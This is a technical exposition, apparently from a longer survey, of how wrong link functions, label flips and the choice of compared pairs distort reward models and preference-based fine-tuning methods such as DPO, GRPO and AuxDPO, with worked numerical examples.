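A learner can assume the wrong link function and still rank every response correctly. The harm from this mistake depends on how engineers use the rewards. Some uses require only the order of the responses to a prompt, while others also require the size of the differences between them.

### Picking the best response or shifting the policy

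In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Replacing every reward $r$ with $h(r)$, where $h$ is any strictly increasing function, doesn't change which response scores highest. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, because the method only compares responses to the same prompt. If a model gives each of three responses a third of the time and $n$ is 4, the user sees the best one about 80% of the time, whether the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000.

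Fine-tuning with a KL penalty depends on the size of rewards, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by the exponential of their reward gap divided by the penalty weight $\tau$. In the earlier example, 10% of labels are flipped and the learner infers a gap of 2.05 instead of 4. At $\tau = 1$, the true gap would multiply the odds of the better response by 55, but the learned gap multiplies them by only 7.7. If the two responses start out equally likely, the trained model gives the worse one 11% of the time instead of 2%.

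Lowering $\tau$ to 0.51 would correct this pair. But for a pair whose true gap is 1, the learner infers a gap of 0.78, and the lower $\tau$ would multiply that pair's odds by 4.6 instead of the correct 2.7. No single $\tau$ corrects both pairs, because the flips shrink large gaps by a larger factor than small ones.

The sizes matter less again when the penalty is very weak. At $\tau = 0.1$, the policy is almost certain to choose the better response in the first pair, whether it uses the true gap or the learned one. But a weak penalty also lets the policy move further toward responses that the reward model overrates.

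As in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the flips also produce gaps that no single set of scores can match. For rewards of 0, 2 and 4, the data for each pair on its own imply a gap of 1.42 between neighboring rewards and 2.05 between the lowest and highest. If each pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit is 0, 1.21 and 2.43. These scores are evenly spaced only because the true rewards are. For true rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the fit is 0, 0.65 and 2.46, so the upper gap is 2.8 times the lower one instead of four times.

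### Learning only the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that fine-tuning needs only the order of rewards. They call a learned reward order-consistent if it ranks any two responses as the true reward does. Bradley-Terry training is one way to aim for this, and they propose an ordinary classifier as another.

The classifier takes one response at a time. Engineers label the response 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, train the classifier to predict the label, and use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, and a larger lead in reward always makes a win more likely, then a response with a higher reward wins more often, so the classifier can rank responses correctly without knowing the shape of the link. The gaps between its scores can still be wrong,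 even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For rewards of 0, 2 and 4, adjacent scores are 2.6 apart instead of 2.

Sun and colleagues also prove that, under strict conditions, a model whose order closely matches the labels will usually match the true order. The theorem guarantees the right order on 70% of pairs only if the model agrees with more than 99% of the labels and annotators are right more than 95% of the time on over 70% of the pairs. Real annotators make too many mistakes to meet the second condition.

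Another of their theorems concerns Bradley-Terry reward models that apply a neural network to fixed embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. It shows that the inferred reward gaps approach the true ones as the data grow, even if each response appears in only one comparison. The theorem assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is smooth, and that few preferences are nearly certain. But the guaranteed convergence is extremely slow for large embeddings. With 4,096 numbers per response and moderate values for the theorem's two other constants, halving the bound on the error would take more than $2^{1000}$ times as many comparisons. The theorem therefore can't explain why reward models work with realistic amounts of data.

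The experiments are more informative. Sun and colleagues found that classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models and that their performance fell less as more labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. They measured how much the true reward improved when they used the learned reward to pick the best of 500 responses. They ran more than 12,000 training set-ups with two Gemma models and one Llama model, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and public reward models supplied the true rewards and simulated the annotators. The set-ups had between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, with between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong.

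These experiments support using a classifier for best-of-$n$ sampling. They don't show how well either method works when the link is wrong, because the simulated annotators always followed a logistic curve. They also don't show whether order is enough for training with a KL penalty, because picking the best of 500 responses can't reveal errors in the size of rewards. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because fine-tuning a language model for every set-up would have taken too much compute.

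### When a wrong link still gives the right weights

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a model with the wrong link can sometimes still recover the relative weights. Ruud gave conditions under which this happens in choice models with the wrong noise distribution in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (1983). Li and Duan proved a version that allows any link in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989).

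Applied to comparisons, their result works as follows. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of two responses, and suppose that choices depend on $z$ only through $\theta^\top z$, the true reward gap. The loss $\ell$ must be convex, as the logistic loss is, and must have a minimum. The features must also satisfy a condition: for any other weights $b$, the average of $b^\top z$ among pairs with the same reward gap must be a constant $k$ times that gap. Then

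$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(b^\top z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\mathbb{E}[b^\top z \mid \theta^\top z]\big)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k\,\theta^\top z)\big]$$

The inequality holds because averaging the input to a convex loss can't raise the average loss. So for any candidate weights, some multiple of the true weights fits at least as well.

Cramer's simulations in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (2005) are consistent with the theorem. With two normally distributed features, each with a true weight of 1, an extreme violation of the logistic assumption reduced both estimated weights to about 0.84 but left their ratio almost unchanged. Cramer also reports that Ruud considered the assumption behind the 1983 result too restrictive to apply generally.

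The condition on the features holds if the feature differences follow a normal distribution or any other elliptical one, meaning that its contours of equal density are ellipses. When the condition fails, the learned reward can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose that a point of clarity and a point of accuracy each add 1 to the true reward. Half the pairs differ only in clarity, by 1 point, and the rest differ only in accuracy, by 4 points. With 10% of labels flipped, the learner infers reward gaps of 0.78 and 2.05, which come to 0.78 per point of clarity and 0.51 per point of accuracy. A response that is 4 points clearer than another then scores 0.5 higher under the learned reward, even if the other is 5 points more accurate and so better by 1.

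This is a serious problem for the claim that order is enough. The learner ranked every training pair correctly, but its errors in the size of rewards made it rank a new pair incorrectly. Best-of-$n$ sampling would then pick the wrong response too.

*A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) calculates how large such errors can be for a simpler method, ordinary regression. In its example, two features are spread evenly over a square, and the second feature's true weight is a third of the first's. With the worst increasing link, which is flat for small values and steep for large ones, regression estimates the second weight as 0.6 of the first. The bound shrinks as the features come closer to satisfying the condition.

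Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, proves that much weaker conditions are enough to recover whether each weight is positive or negative. But correct signs don't guarantee correct trade-offs. In one of Guggisberg's simulations, people differed in how consistently they chose, and the fitted model didn't account for this. The true weights were −2 and 1, but the closest logistic fit gave −0.80 and 0.75.

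The evidence is mixed on whether language-model features meet the condition. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that activations at several points in language models are roughly normally distributed, apart from a few outliers with heavy tails. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the largest five dimensions hold about 19% of the total variance on average. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) finds that the embeddings of toxic and safe text vary much more in some directions than in others. This unevenness doesn't violate the condition by itself, since an ellipse can be long and thin. But *Learning What to Forget* also finds that toxic and safe text differ along dozens of directions, and a mixture of distinct groups is generally not elliptical.

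The theorem requires the differences between two responses to the same prompt to be elliptically distributed, and these studies did not measure those differences. Even if each prompt's differences were normal, pooling prompts that vary in different features could break the condition, as in the example of clarity and accuracy. The theorem also takes the features as given, but a reward model usually learns them during training. The condition therefore probably does not hold exactly, and nobody knows how much the usual violations distort a reward model.

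### Decisions that depend on size

The size of rewards also matters when an action has uncertain outcomes. Suppose a model can either give a cautious answer worth 1 or guess. A correct guess is worth 2 and a wrong one −20. If 90% of guesses are right, guessing is worth −0.2 on average, so the model should be cautious. If 10% of labels are flipped and each pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry learner assigns a reward of 0 to a wrong guess, 1.91 to the cautious answer and 2.56 to a correct guess. The order is still correct, but guessing now appears to be worth 2.31 on average, more than the cautious answer.

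The same problem arises when developers add rewards. Suppose response A is more helpful than B by 4, and B is safer than A by 3, so A is better overall by 1. If 10% of the helpfulness labels are flipped but the safety labels are accurate, the learned helpfulness gap shrinks to 2.05 and B scores higher overall by 0.95. The summed reward ranks the two responses incorrectly even though each reward model ranks them correctly on its own criterion.

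Fine-tuning can also improve a model's answer to one prompt while making its answer to another worse, because the same network answers both. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method that learns only which response is better can always find the best available model. Their proof uses two models, one better on the first of two prompts and the other better on the second. Two developers who agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but disagree about which prompt matters more, would give identical comparisons and want different models.

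A Bradley-Terry learner tries to infer the size of reward differences from how often annotators agree. Whitfill and Slocum object that agreement doesn't measure size. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, but the second difference matters far more.

They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 answers. Annotators said this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one experiment, people also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO that fits the stated amounts picked the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

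The two methods also gave different results when used to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On held-out pairs, the trained models produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% without. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by how much people would pay, the figures were 56.7% with payments and 52.8% without. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style. One would expect these results if payments shift training toward important differences, but the payments were hypothetical and the gains from real data were modest.

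### Normalising rewards within a group

Some reinforcement-learning methods partly remove the dependence on the size of rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 therefore has no effect, but a transformation that shrinks some gaps between rewards more than others still affects training.

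Suppose four responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 9, and a reward model gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| True reward | Normalised | Learned reward | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 1 | −0.57 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.28 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 1.70 | 3 | 1.34 |

GRPO makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. With the learned rewards, it therefore makes the third response more likely, when the true rewards would make it less likely. This error remains even though the order is correct and normalisation has removed the scale.

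Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information that may have been correct. If two answers to one prompt differ in reward by 0.1 and two answers to another differ by 10, both pairs become −1 and 1, and the training signal no longer shows that the choice between answers matters more for the second prompt.

### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy predicts how well a policy trains. They treated the scores of a strong reward model as the true rewards and trained five other reward models on different mixtures of data. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate. After putting all six on the same scale,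 they used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

Fine-tuning with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than fine-tuning with some less accurate ones. Razin and colleagues explain this with reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards of the policy's own responses are. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, their lower bound on this time is ten times higher.

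After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to be an extreme case, so they are weak evidence about reward models in general. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate models usually reached the same true reward while moving less from the starting policy.

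Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$ sampling. The same squeezed reward model would therefore be ideal for choosing among finished responses but would train a policy slowly.

Policies also got worse in tests where researchers changed the link itself. In *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the true link was linear but most of the methods assumed a logistic one. Performance dropped for PPO with a reward model and for an online version of DPO, as it did for DPO in Kallus's tests. A method that used only the direction of preferences to improve the policy kept about the same performance and did best. So an algorithm can train a good policy without knowing the sizes of rewards, at least in the two control tasks tested, but it has to be designed to do so.

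Assuming a moderately wrong link may also be better than assuming none. *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026) compares a method that assumes a logistic link with one that learns only where the better choice changes. The logistic method lost less reward when the true link was close to logistic, but this advantage disappeared as the true link became less similar to it.

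### Learning how strong a preference is

If the size of rewards matters and single choices reveal it poorly, engineers can look for other evidence of how strong preferences are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as how quickly an annotator answered or how many annotators agreed. It uses these signals only to rank comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, so an answer given twice as fast need not reflect a preference twice as strong. The ranking is done within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as comparisons by the same annotator.

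For a group of $k$ comparisons in that order, let $s_j$ be the learned reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses in comparison $j$. The method maximises

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(s_j)}{1 + \sum_{l=j}^{k}\exp(s_l)}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model with an extra item at the bottom whose score is fixed at 0. The extra item pushes every gap to be positive, and the ranking pushes stronger preferences to have larger gaps. With only one comparison in the group, the formula is the Bradley-Terry probability, so engineers can mix in data without a strength signal.

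Kaufmann and colleagues test whether a model has learned sizes as well as order by correlating the absolute sizes of the true and learned reward gaps. In simulations with known rewards, ResponseRank learned the sizes better than a Bradley-Terry model. It matched the Bradley-Terry results with only 61% to 83% as much data. It also predicted choices more accurately, which supports the idea that learning sizes better helps a model order new pairs correctly.

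The results on real text depended on which signal of preference strength was used. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each comparison, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Ranking comparisons by how much the annotators agreed improved accuracy by 3 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using annotators' statements about whether their preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings.

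Agreement, the signal that worked, requires several people to label each pair. It also can't distinguish a weak preference that everyone shares from strong preferences that point in opposite directions. Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies only in small control tasks, where average results generally improved but the differences were often within the margin of error. They leave fine-tuning a language model on these rewards to future work.

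## How the choice of compared responses changes the learned reward

The choice of which responses to show annotators together affects only how quickly the learner finds the true reward, provided the learner's model is correct. If the model is wrong, this choice also affects which reward the learner finds, even with unlimited data.

In the earlier example of a divided population, 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry learner gives B the highest reward, in line with Borda count. But if they compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the learner gives A the highest reward, even though no one's preferences have changed.

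### When comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset and make no assumption about how annotators choose. Each entry has a prompt, a winner and a loser. For a given prompt, let $N(a, b)$ be the share of entries in which response $a$ beat response $b$. A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce every preference rate in the data exactly when, for each prompt, some positive function $h$ satisfies

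$$\frac{N(a, b)}{N(b, a)} = \frac{h(a)}{h(b)}$$

The left side is the odds that $a$ beats $b$. These odds must equal the ratio of the values of $h$ for the two responses, and the reward is the logarithm of $h$.

One way to check this is to multiply the odds around a loop, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. Each value of $h$ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product must be 1. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, all three odds are 9 to 1 and the product is 729. Flipped labels cause a much smaller violation in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, where flipping 10% of labels gives a product of 1.15.

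*Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses the same check and describes an error that the check can't detect. If annotators consistently favor a familiar format, every response in that format gets a fixed bonus. The odds still pass the check, but the learned reward includes the bonus.

Engineers can guarantee a good fit by drawing the winners and losers for each prompt independently. For example, they might take every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two models give a response, the odds factorise and the reward is

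$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

A response that the strong model gives 6% of the time and the weak model 2% of the time has a reward of $\log 3$, or 1.1. This reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak model to give a response, which may not be the same as quality. If the strong model uses bullet points more often than the weak model does, responses with bullet points will tend to get higher rewards.

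Data can also fit the model when winners and losers are not drawn independently. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry rule produce data that fit, even though whether a response wins depends on the response it was compared with. Pukdee and colleagues prove only that some independent way of drawing winners and losers would give the same preference rates.

They warn that the model may be wrong when each winner is an edited version of the loser, because the two are then far from independent. Some current methods use such pairs. For example, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) trains models for mathematical reasoning on failed attempts paired with corrected versions. Each pair shares most of its structure, so the comparison focuses on the mistake. But, as with the users' edits discussed earlier, no finite reward gap fits a pair that the correction always wins. And if these are the only pairs, no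 two corrections are compared with each other, so their relative rewards depend on how the network generalises.

### A compromise weighted by frequency

When no set of rewards fits every pair, training settles on the closest fit, as with any maximum-likelihood method whose model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show exactly what "closest" means here. Apart from a constant, the training loss is proportional to

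$$\sum_{x,\,\{y, y'\}} w(x, y, y')\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(y \text{ over } y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)\Big)$$

where $w$ is the share of comparisons that involve that prompt and pair. If some reward function fits every pair, it makes every term zero, whatever the weights. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and pairs that appear more often have more influence. In the example with A, B and C, equal weights lead the model to predict that A beats B only 42% of the time. Extra comparisons of A with B pull this prediction toward the true 60%.

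A simulation tested the theorem with 16 items and a known reward. One dataset fitted the Bradley-Terry model, and the other had added rock-paper-scissors cycles, chosen to leave the best Bradley-Terry fit unchanged. After 131,072 comparisons, the error in the learned reward had fallen to 0.10 without cycles and 0.07 with them. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 0.028 without cycles and 0.066 with them. The error with cycles was still falling slowly, but some of it would remain even with unlimited data.

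The reward error in this test is the distance from the best compromise, so the low figures show that training found the compromise, but not that the compromise described anyone's preferences well. Both datasets also had the same mix of pairs, so the test doesn't measure how much a different mix would change the result.

### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is correct, the choice of pairs affects how many comparisons the learner needs. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that matter. The margin is the size of the true reward gap between two responses. When the margin is large, the learner can make a large error and still rank the two correctly. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences between responses that matter in the test pairs:

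$$\lambda = \min_{f,\,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two different reward functions that the learner can represent, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the rewards that $f$ gives the two responses in a pair. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree considerably on the test pairs. The earlier case, where the two responses in a pair always have the same length, is an extreme example. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $\lambda$ is closely related to the curvature $c$ in the earlier bound.

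A second simulation varied how good the losing responses were. Connectivity was 3.3 with losers drawn uniformly, 0.03 when the draw strongly favoured bad losers and 0.006 when it strongly favoured good ones. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. Each model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. They tested all four on pairs from UltraFeedback, using another reward model's scores as the correct labels.

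| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit, had the smallest margin but led to better accuracy than hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two datasets with low connectivity. UltraFeedback, which had a large margin and fairly high connectivity, did best. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both, but four datasets are too few to separate these effects from others. UltraFeedback came from the same source as the test set, and hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so their annotators may have judged by different standards.

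### When the policy can't represent the reward

The choice of pairs can also matter when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so training can't adjust the probability of each response separately. This limits the rewards DPO can learn, because DPO represents the reward through the policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that if no available policy corresponds to the true reward, DPO finds the closest implicit reward that the policy can represent, again weighted by how often each pair appears.

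Their example has one prompt and three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to

$$e^{\theta}, \quad e^{-\theta}, \quad 1$$

The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so each response starts with a probability of one third. DPO's implicit rewards are $\tau\theta$ for the middle response, $-\tau\theta$ for the best and 0 for the worst, so no value of $\theta$ gives both the middle and the best response a higher reward than the worst.

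Suppose most comparisons are between the middle response and the worst. Annotators usually prefer the middle one, so DPO raises $\theta$ to match. This also lowers the probability of the best response, and too few comparisons include that response to prevent the drop.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that this happens when one pair is dominant enough and the KL penalty is heavy. The following figures are for the example with unlimited data and $\tau = 1$, and are not from the paper. "Mostly" means that one pair is 20 times as common as each of the others.

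| Training | Probability of the best response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, mostly best against middle | 50% | 2.20 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 16% | 1.86 |
| Two-stage training with the correct reward | 66% | 2.42 |

The last of the three DPO mixes makes the policy worse than it was before training. DPO starts to make the policy worse once comparisons of the middle and worst responses are about 3.6 times as common as each of the other pairs. Neither more comparisons in the same proportions nor a better optimiser would help. The reference policy already produces every response often enough, so poor coverage isn't the cause.

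Two-stage training avoids the problem in this example because its reward model can give each response its own score. The reward model learns the correct rewards from any of these mixes, and the second stage then finds the best policy that a single $\theta$ allows.

### Adding the missing freedom to DPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the comparisons without changing the policy, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not affect two-stage training when the policy stays close to the reference.

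In the example, a small change in $\theta$ moves probability between the middle and best responses and hardly affects the worst. Adding the same amount to the rewards of the middle and best responses therefore doesn't change which direction is better, and neither does adding anything to the worst. With $\tau = 1$, AuxDPO can fit all three rewards by setting $\theta = -0.5$ and using offsets of 2.5 for the middle and best responses and 1 for the worst:

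$$-0.5 + 2.5 = 2, \qquad 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, \qquad 0 + 1 = 1$$

The fit is exact, so the mix of pairs no longer matters. The policy's average reward is 2.20, compared with 2.42 for two-stage training, because the rule for choosing offsets is accurate only near the reference policy. The difference disappears as the KL penalty increases.

For a large language model, calculating which offsets are allowed would take too much computation, so the practical version of AuxDPO penalizes disallowed offsets within each batch. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, training each either on UltraFeedback or on part of the benchmark used for testing. In all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, AuxDPO improved the ranking of preferred answers over rejected ones more than DPO did. IPO, another variant of DPO, beat AuxDPO in one combination.

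Before training with DPO or AuxDPO, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 25% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. Training on other MMLU-Pro questions instead raised it to 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO.

These large gains don't prove that AuxDPO works for the proposed reason. The offsets might also absorb mislabelled comparisons, for example. In a further test, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable. This gives the explanation some support, because the theory predicts that DPO will have the most trouble with policies that have so few adjustable parameters.

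### Two-stage training compared with DPO

In two-stage training, the reward model may also be too limited. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited. They judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the optimal policy? | Which method does better |
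|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No, with the same limits | Neither |
| No | No, with looser or tighter limits | Either one, depending on the problem |

It isn't obvious which row describes real systems. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its policy had up to 175 billion, which suggests that the reward model is the weaker part. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to fall short, because its task is harder. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each word while accounting for everything that might follow, so even a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

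This also makes DPO need more data in some cases. Suppose the reward for a response depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Shi and colleagues construct a two-word task in which a practical reward-learning method has an error of at most about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ after $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. With 1,000 features, of which 5 matter, and 5,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.08 and 0.2, ignoring constants. DPO's bound shrinks faster, so above roughly 29,000 comparisons the bounds no longer show an advantage for this method. A slower method that searches for the few features that matter has a smaller error bound, about $k \log d / n$, and keeps its advantage over DPO.

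They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, using another model's scores as the true reward. The results agreed with the theory when either the reward model or the policy was limited. Reward learning also did better than DPO as they reduced the data from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000. These experiments are too small to settle which method is better for current models.

### Whether fresh comparisons correct the reward

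Developers often collect new comparisons during training, using responses from the current policy. This changes the mix of pairs in every round, so it could either correct the learned reward or make it wrong in a different way.

If the comparison model is correct, comparing fresh responses from the current policy helps considerably. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) assumes Bradley-Terry annotators and a policy class that contains the optimal policy. Each round of DPO brings the policy closer to the optimum, so its next responses are more informative about what it still has to learn. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while a method that samples only from the starting policy needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Reaching an error of 0.01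 instead of 0.1 therefore takes about twice as many comparisons with fresh responses and 100 times as many without them. If the policy class doesn't contain the optimal policy, an extra error term remains.

Shi and colleagues find that when the reward model is adequate and only the policy is limited, DPO can do worse than two-stage training, even with fresh comparisons drawn in a way designed to match the true objective. But when the reward model and policy have the same limits, DPO with fresh comparisons can beat both ordinary DPO and two-stage training. A limited learner can't be accurate everywhere, and fresh data can make it more accurate on the responses the policy gives.

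If annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fresh comparisons change DPO's optimal policy. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO gives the same result for every mix of compared responses only if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The proof assumes a policy that can set every response's probability freely. Suppose this policy ends up the same for every mix, including one that consists almost entirely of two responses. It then has to match people's preference between those two. Since this is true of any two responses, a single set of rewards must match all the preferences.

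In the example with A, B and C, training the policy changes which response the learner ranks first. When both responses in each pair come from the same policy, the learner ranks responses by their chance of beating a random response from that policy. A therefore comes first once C makes up less than 20% of the policy's responses. Suppose the policy starts by giving each response a third of the time, and take $\tau = 1$. In the first round, B's learned reward is 0.31 higher than A's, and training reduces C's share to 11%. In the second round, with new comparisons from the updated policy, A's reward is 0.19 higher than B's, and A stays ahead in later rounds. People who favour majority rule would call this change a correction, since 60% of people prefer A to B, while those who chose Borda count over all three responses would call it an error.

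A wrong link is less of a problem here. Chen and colleagues study IPO, which ranks responses in the same way, and prove that the mix of compared responses can't change the ranking if preferences are strongly transitive. This means the responses can be ordered so that, for any three, the preference for the first over the third is at least as strong as the preference for the first over the second or the second over the third. Preferences produced by any non-decreasing link satisfy this condition, so if each response can have its own reward, a wrong link changes only the sizes of the gaps between rewards. The divided population doesn't satisfy it, because A beats C less often than B does.

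Repeated rounds can also prevent the policy from settling. Suppose three responses each beat the next one 90% of the time in a cycle, and every comparison is between responses from the current policy. According to Chen and colleagues' formulas, IPO with a fixed reference policy always settles if $\tau$ is above 0.35, but can oscillate forever if it is below 0.23. As a response becomes less common, the others gain less from beating it, so the policy keeps shifting towards a different response. If the reference policy mostly follows the current one, with a weight of 0.9, oscillation can start at any $\tau$ below 0.53. When preferences are strongly transitive, the policy can instead end up giving the same response almost every time. Chen and colleagues find similar behaviour in DPO.

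They checked these predictions on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses, the researchers picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This produced 118 sets of four responses whose preferences formed cycles and 4,924 whose preferences were strongly transitive. When $\tau$ was smaller or the reference followed the policy more closely, policies oscillated more on the sets with cycles and became more concentrated on the strongly transitive sets. The researchers only iterated the formulas and didn't train a language model. The cycles also came partly from judging different pairs by different qualities, so the test provides little evidence about how often real annotators' preferences form cycles.

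Developers can reduce these risks by mixing in comparisons from a fixed source, keeping the reference policy fixed, or using a stronger KL penalty. They can also keep sampling frequency from determining the learning target. Frauen and colleagues do this for leaderboards by first estimating the log-odds for each pair of language models and then fitting Bradley-Terry scores that give every pair equal weight. For fine-tuning, engineers could approximate this by giving more weight to comparisons that the current policy rarely produces, although a few rare pairs would add a lot of noise. They would still have to decide whether near-copies of a response should count separately.
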